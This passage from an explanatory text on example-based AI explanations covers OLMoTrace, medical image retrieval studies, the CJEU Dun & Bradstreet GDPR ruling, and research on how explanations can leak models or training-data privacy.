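The watering cans would be more informative about the mistake, because they suggest what the network had confused the teapot with. Typical teapots mainly show the user what kind of drawing the game accepts. So the examples that improved users' opinion of the network more were probably the less informative ones. The study also measured how well people felt they understood the system, and in the insulin experiment that feeling was almost unrelated to correct predictions.

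### Matching a chatbot's words to its training text

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for users of OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is public. When someone switches it on, it highlights phrases in the chatbot's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and lists documents that contain them. For one of the models, it searches 3.2 billion documents totaling 4.6 trillion tokens.

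To make this fast, the developers sort the training text in advance. They list every position in the text, in alphabetical order of the words that start there. If the entire training text were "the bank refused the loan", the list would be:

1. bank refused the loan
2. loan
3. refused the loan
4. the bank refused the loan
5. the loan

If the chatbot writes "the bank approved", the phrase belongs alphabetically between entries 3 and 4. No other entry can share more opening words with the phrase than these two do, so the software checks only them and finds a match for "the bank". The real index has 12 parts, and finding the right place in each takes about 40 steps, because each step halves the part of the list left to search.

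OLMoTrace turns these matches into a display in five steps:

1. It finds the longest match starting at each word of the answer, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the least probable phrases, judging by how common their tokens are in the training data. This favours long phrases with unusual words. It keeps one phrase for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each phrase, at random if there are more.
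4. It merges overlapping phrases, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, the word-matching formula, by how well they fit the question and the answer.

In a test on 98 conversations, the answers averaged 458 tokens, and the first three steps took about 4.5 seconds. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* illustrates why with a model's short biography of the singer Celine Dion, in which one of the matching phrases is "performing at a young age and gained". Those words could come from a biography of almost any singer, and the model would probably have written them without training on any particular one. The model may also have learned a fact from documents that word it differently, which an exact search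 can't find. To show that a document influenced the answer, someone would have to retrain the model without that document.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that exact matching can easily miss a source when variables are renamed. The researchers renamed variables in code snippets and tried to find the originals. OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranks. Every renamed variable interrupts the match, which leaves short fragments that many programs share.

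The part of an answer that most needs explaining may have hardly any matches in the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by an OLMo model. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% were in its explanation, and 1% were in the decision. A decision takes fewer words than the reasoning, so a small share is expected. But a user who wanted to know why the model had judged an action wrong would mostly have found where its wording came from.

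OLMoTrace is more useful for checking facts. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user could open a matching document, follow the link to the original web page and decide whether to trust it. This works even if that page had no effect on the model.

### Similar images for pathologists and radiologists

Doctors also look up past cases to check a judgement. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) built SMILY, a prototype that takes an image of a tissue sample and finds similar images from past patients, along with their diagnoses. A deep network measures the similarity. SMILY doesn't make a diagnosis, so the past cases are evidence about the patient and don't explain a model's decision.

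The images closest to the sample by the network's measure aren't always medically relevant. A pathologist may care about one small gland in an image that mostly shows other tissue. SMILY therefore lets pathologists crop the image, pick results they want more of, or move a slider for a concept such as "fused glands". To make a slider, pathologists label images that do or don't show the concept, and software finds the direction in the network's activations that separates the two groups. Moving the slider shifts the search in that direction.

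Twelve pathologists each assessed six difficult prostate images, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary similar-image search. They rated both systems from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Ordinary search | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort required | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust in the system's benevolence | 2.6 | 5.8 |
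| Would continue using it | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All these differences were significant, but SMILY had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55). Each system was used for only 36 assessments, and Cai and colleagues say that detecting a subtle difference would take a full clinical trial. Both systems showed similar cases, so the study measured the benefit of controlling the search, not of seeing examples at all.

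The pathologists also learned about the network by adjusting the search controls and seeing how the results changed. This helped them tell the network's errors from their own. At its highest setting, the slider for fused glands sometimes brought up harmless tissue with small dots that looked like fused glands. A pathologist can recognise that mistake, but a patient looking at the same images probably couldn't.

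Studies with radiologists give better evidence about speed than about accuracy. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) tested a search tool for chest scans with eight radiologists. Each read 27 scans without the tool and, about a year later, 27 different scans with it. After statistical adjustment, reading time was 31% shorter with the tool. The abstract reports that accuracy rose from 34.7% to 42.2%, which was not a significant increase. According to the detailed results, however, those figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up, and accuracy across all readings rose from 44.9% to 46.7%. The tool also suggested possible diagnoses and linked to reference articles, so the time saved can't all be attributed to the similar scans.

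In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025), two trainee radiologists read 14 scans each without a commercial search tool, then read the same scans with it six weeks later. They made 10 correct diagnoses out of 28 the first time and 13 the second, and all of the improvement came from one trainee. The trainees found the tool relevant in about half the cases where they used it, while an experienced radiologist found it relevant in 27 of 28, though one expert isn't much evidence. Böttcher and colleagues had expected trainees to benefit most, and suggest that the trainees may have had more trouble interpreting the results.

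### What people say they want

*EUCA* reports interviews with 32 lay people about explanations for AI-assisted decisions in health, safety, finance and education. Participants selected and sorted cards showing twelve forms of explanation, including decision rules, decision trees, and similar, typical and counterfactual examples.

The interviews showed that every form of explanation, including rules, trees and examples, had advantages and drawbacks. People's needs also depended on their goal, such as detecting bias, settling a disagreement with the system, learning from it or getting a better outcome. In *EUCA*'s house-price example, a seller may want to know how to raise a property's estimated value, while an estate agent may want to know why the estimate differs from their own.

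Interviews can show which formats people are willing to read and which questions they want answered. A bank that tested only whether applicants could predict its network's decisions might never learn that they mainly wanted to know how to get approved next time. But choosing the card with a rule on it doesn't show that someone could apply the rule, or that the rule describes the network correctly. The participants judged simple mock-ups, and 32 people are too few to show how common a preference is.

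People may also like an explanation because it reassures them. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, in which those who saw similar cases judged the network's mistakes to be more correct. If a bank let its customers vote on the format of explanations, they could choose the one that makes the bank's errors look most reasonable.

### What a person is owed under EU law

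Ana may have a legal right to an explanation, whatever format she prefers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what people can demand after a fully automated decision.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the case, a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It claimed that trade secrets exempted it from disclosing more. A court in Vienna had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose to her, and asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

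The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let her challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

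The Court also said that the Vienna court could accept, as sufficiently clear, an explanation of how far different data would have changed CK's result. With the toy formula from the beginning, the bank could tell Ana that it would have approved her if her debts had been below 32.5% of her income instead of 45%. It could add that with one fewer late payment, her score would have been exactly zero, which is still a refusal. A bank with a deep network could make similar statements by changing her data and running the network again. But it would know the result only for the values it tried, since a network's output can switch between approval and refusal more than once as an input changes.

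A company can't automatically refuse to give an explanation because of trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's protected data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

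### Would a list of similar cases be enough?

Examples alone probably wouldn't give Ana the explanation the Court requires. If the bank sent her the files of five refused applicants, she wouldn't know which of her data it had used or what to challenge. If it had found those applicants by comparing raw files, the list wouldn't depend on the network, so it couldn't describe the principles "actually applied". EU guidelines that the Court cites call for "real, tangible examples" to illustrate the significance and consequences of a decision, not the logic behind it.

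A counterfactual statement is more promising because it identifies an input and the change to it that would have altered the result. But the Court didn't say that such a statement would always be enough. Telling Ana about the 32.5% limit explains how her debts affected the result, but not why two late payments counted against her as much as they did.

The dispute did involve a list of other cases, but as a way to check the explanation rather than as the explanation itself. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that Dun & Bradstreet should explain the decision by giving CK the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether this information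 was true. The Court of Justice required a less technical explanation, but it allowed for the authority or court to examine other people's data where necessary.

A bank whose model is a short formula can at least describe the procedure in plain language without first working out what the model does, though the judgment doesn't require banks to use simple models.

### Examples can give away the model

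Companies might still prefer examples because they seem to explain decisions without revealing how the model works, but counterfactual examples can help outsiders copy the model. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, and several of them show this. In one study, attackers made 1,000 queries to a model trained on income records and built a copy that agreed with it about 93% of the time. They knew how each input was distributed, but not how the inputs varied together. Another team used counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees exactly.

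Ana's formula has four numbers, the starting value of 2 and three weights. Multiplying them all by the same positive number would change no decisions, so only their proportions matter. If the bank reveals only three suitably different points exactly on the boundary between approval and refusal, anyone can solve for the proportions and work out every decision the bank will make. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study that recovers linear models in this way when the counterfactuals are exact.

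The bank could protect its model better by showing real past applicants, who rarely fall exactly on the decision boundary, but it would then disclose those applicants' data.

### Examples can expose people in the training data

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested how much an outsider could learn from a system that explained its predictions with influential examples. Suppose Ben's neighbour knows his financial details and wants to find out whether he was in the bank's training data. The neighbour submits those details as a new application. If the system returns Ben's own record as an influential example, he was certainly in the training data. This kind of attack is called membership inference. With hospital data, it could reveal that someone had been a patient.

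The researchers trained logistic regressions on three datasets and calculated each example's influence by retraining without it. They then entered every training record as a query. The table shows how often a record was returned as one of its own most influential examples.

| Training data | One example shown | Five shown | Ten shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 images of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |
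| 2,000 hospital patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| 2,000 income records | 10% | 21% | 28% |

People with unusual records were often at greater risk, because such records tend to have more influence on a model. Children up to the age of ten made up only 0.2% of the hospital data, and the system revealed all of them when it showed five examples. But in the income data, it revealed only 1% of people under 20 and 16% of Black people, compared with 21% of people overall. Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary but troubling, since one reason for demanding explanations is to protect minorities from biased models.

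They also tried to recover whole datasets without knowing any records in advance. Random queries kept returning the same few influential examples, so the attack calculated where the examples already found would have no influence and sent its next query there to reveal a different one. It recovered 99.4% of the dog and fish data, but only 4.6% of the income records and 4.0% of the hospital patients.

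The difference comes mainly from the number of inputs, which limits how many records this attack can find. The image data had 2,048 inputs per example, while the income and hospital data had 104 and 127. A simpler attack, which entered each revealed record as the next query, did better on those two datasets. It typically recovered slightly more than 8% of the income records and 11% of the patients. A bank whose model uses a few dozen inputs is therefore unlikely to lose its whole archive to such attacks, but leaking even a few real customers' files would be serious.

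The attacks assume that the system returns complete records. Removing names would help, but the neighbour in the example could still recognise Ben from his income and debts. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes showing influential training examples as a direct breach of privacy.

Other kinds of explanation leak information less directly. Shokri and colleagues found that the spread of an attribution's scores can help an attacker guess whether a record was in the training data. A record's distance from its counterfactual can also help, because it may differ between records inside and outside the training data. In one test on credit data that Oksuz and colleagues describe, attackers identified about 5% of the people in the training data at a 1% false alarm rate. In several tests on other data, attackers did little better than guessing.

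Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. They report that in *DeepLeak* (2026), which tested 15 explanation methods on images, protective changes to the explanations reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. These defences suit explanations made of scores, where a developer can add noise or hide small values. They may suit example-based explanations less well, because obscuring enough details in a past applicant's file to protect that person may also remove the details that made the file a useful example.

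Researchers in medical imaging have tried to solve this problem by altering the examples. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) argues that a case shown as an explanation must protect the patient's privacy, remain intelligible and keep the evidence that made it useful. *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement* (Montenegro and Cardoso, 2023) describes a network that separates the features that identify a patient from those that show the disease, then replaces the identifying features with artificial ones. The doctor sees a realistic image with the original medical content. But this image was never in the training data, and the doctor has to trust a second network to have preserved all the relevant signs of disease.

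### Whoever chooses the examples can mislead

The selection of examples can mislead even if every file is genuine and every customer has agreed to share it. Suppose the 20 past applicants most similar to Ana include 9 whom the bank refused and 11 whom it approved. The bank could make its refusal of Ana look inevitable by showing her five of the refusals, while her lawyer could make it look arbitrary by showing a judge five of the approvals.

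The bank can also influence the result through its choice of distance measure. Recording income in different units was enough to change Ben's nearest neighbour from someone who defaulted to someone who repaid. The examples can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive, because software that always picks the closest cases can leave out the most informative one.

A bank can reduce this risk by fixing the selection rule before it sees the case, publishing the rule, and stating how many similar applicants it approved and refused. An authority with access to all the records could then check whether the bank had followed the rule. The Vienna expert's proposed list would have covered a full year of scores, which leaves much less room for self-serving selection than five hand-picked files.

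Companies can also mislead people about a simple model, for instance by publishing one formula and using another. But if the bank gave Ana a formula, she could put in her own data and check whether the result matched the bank's decision, which she can't do with five files.
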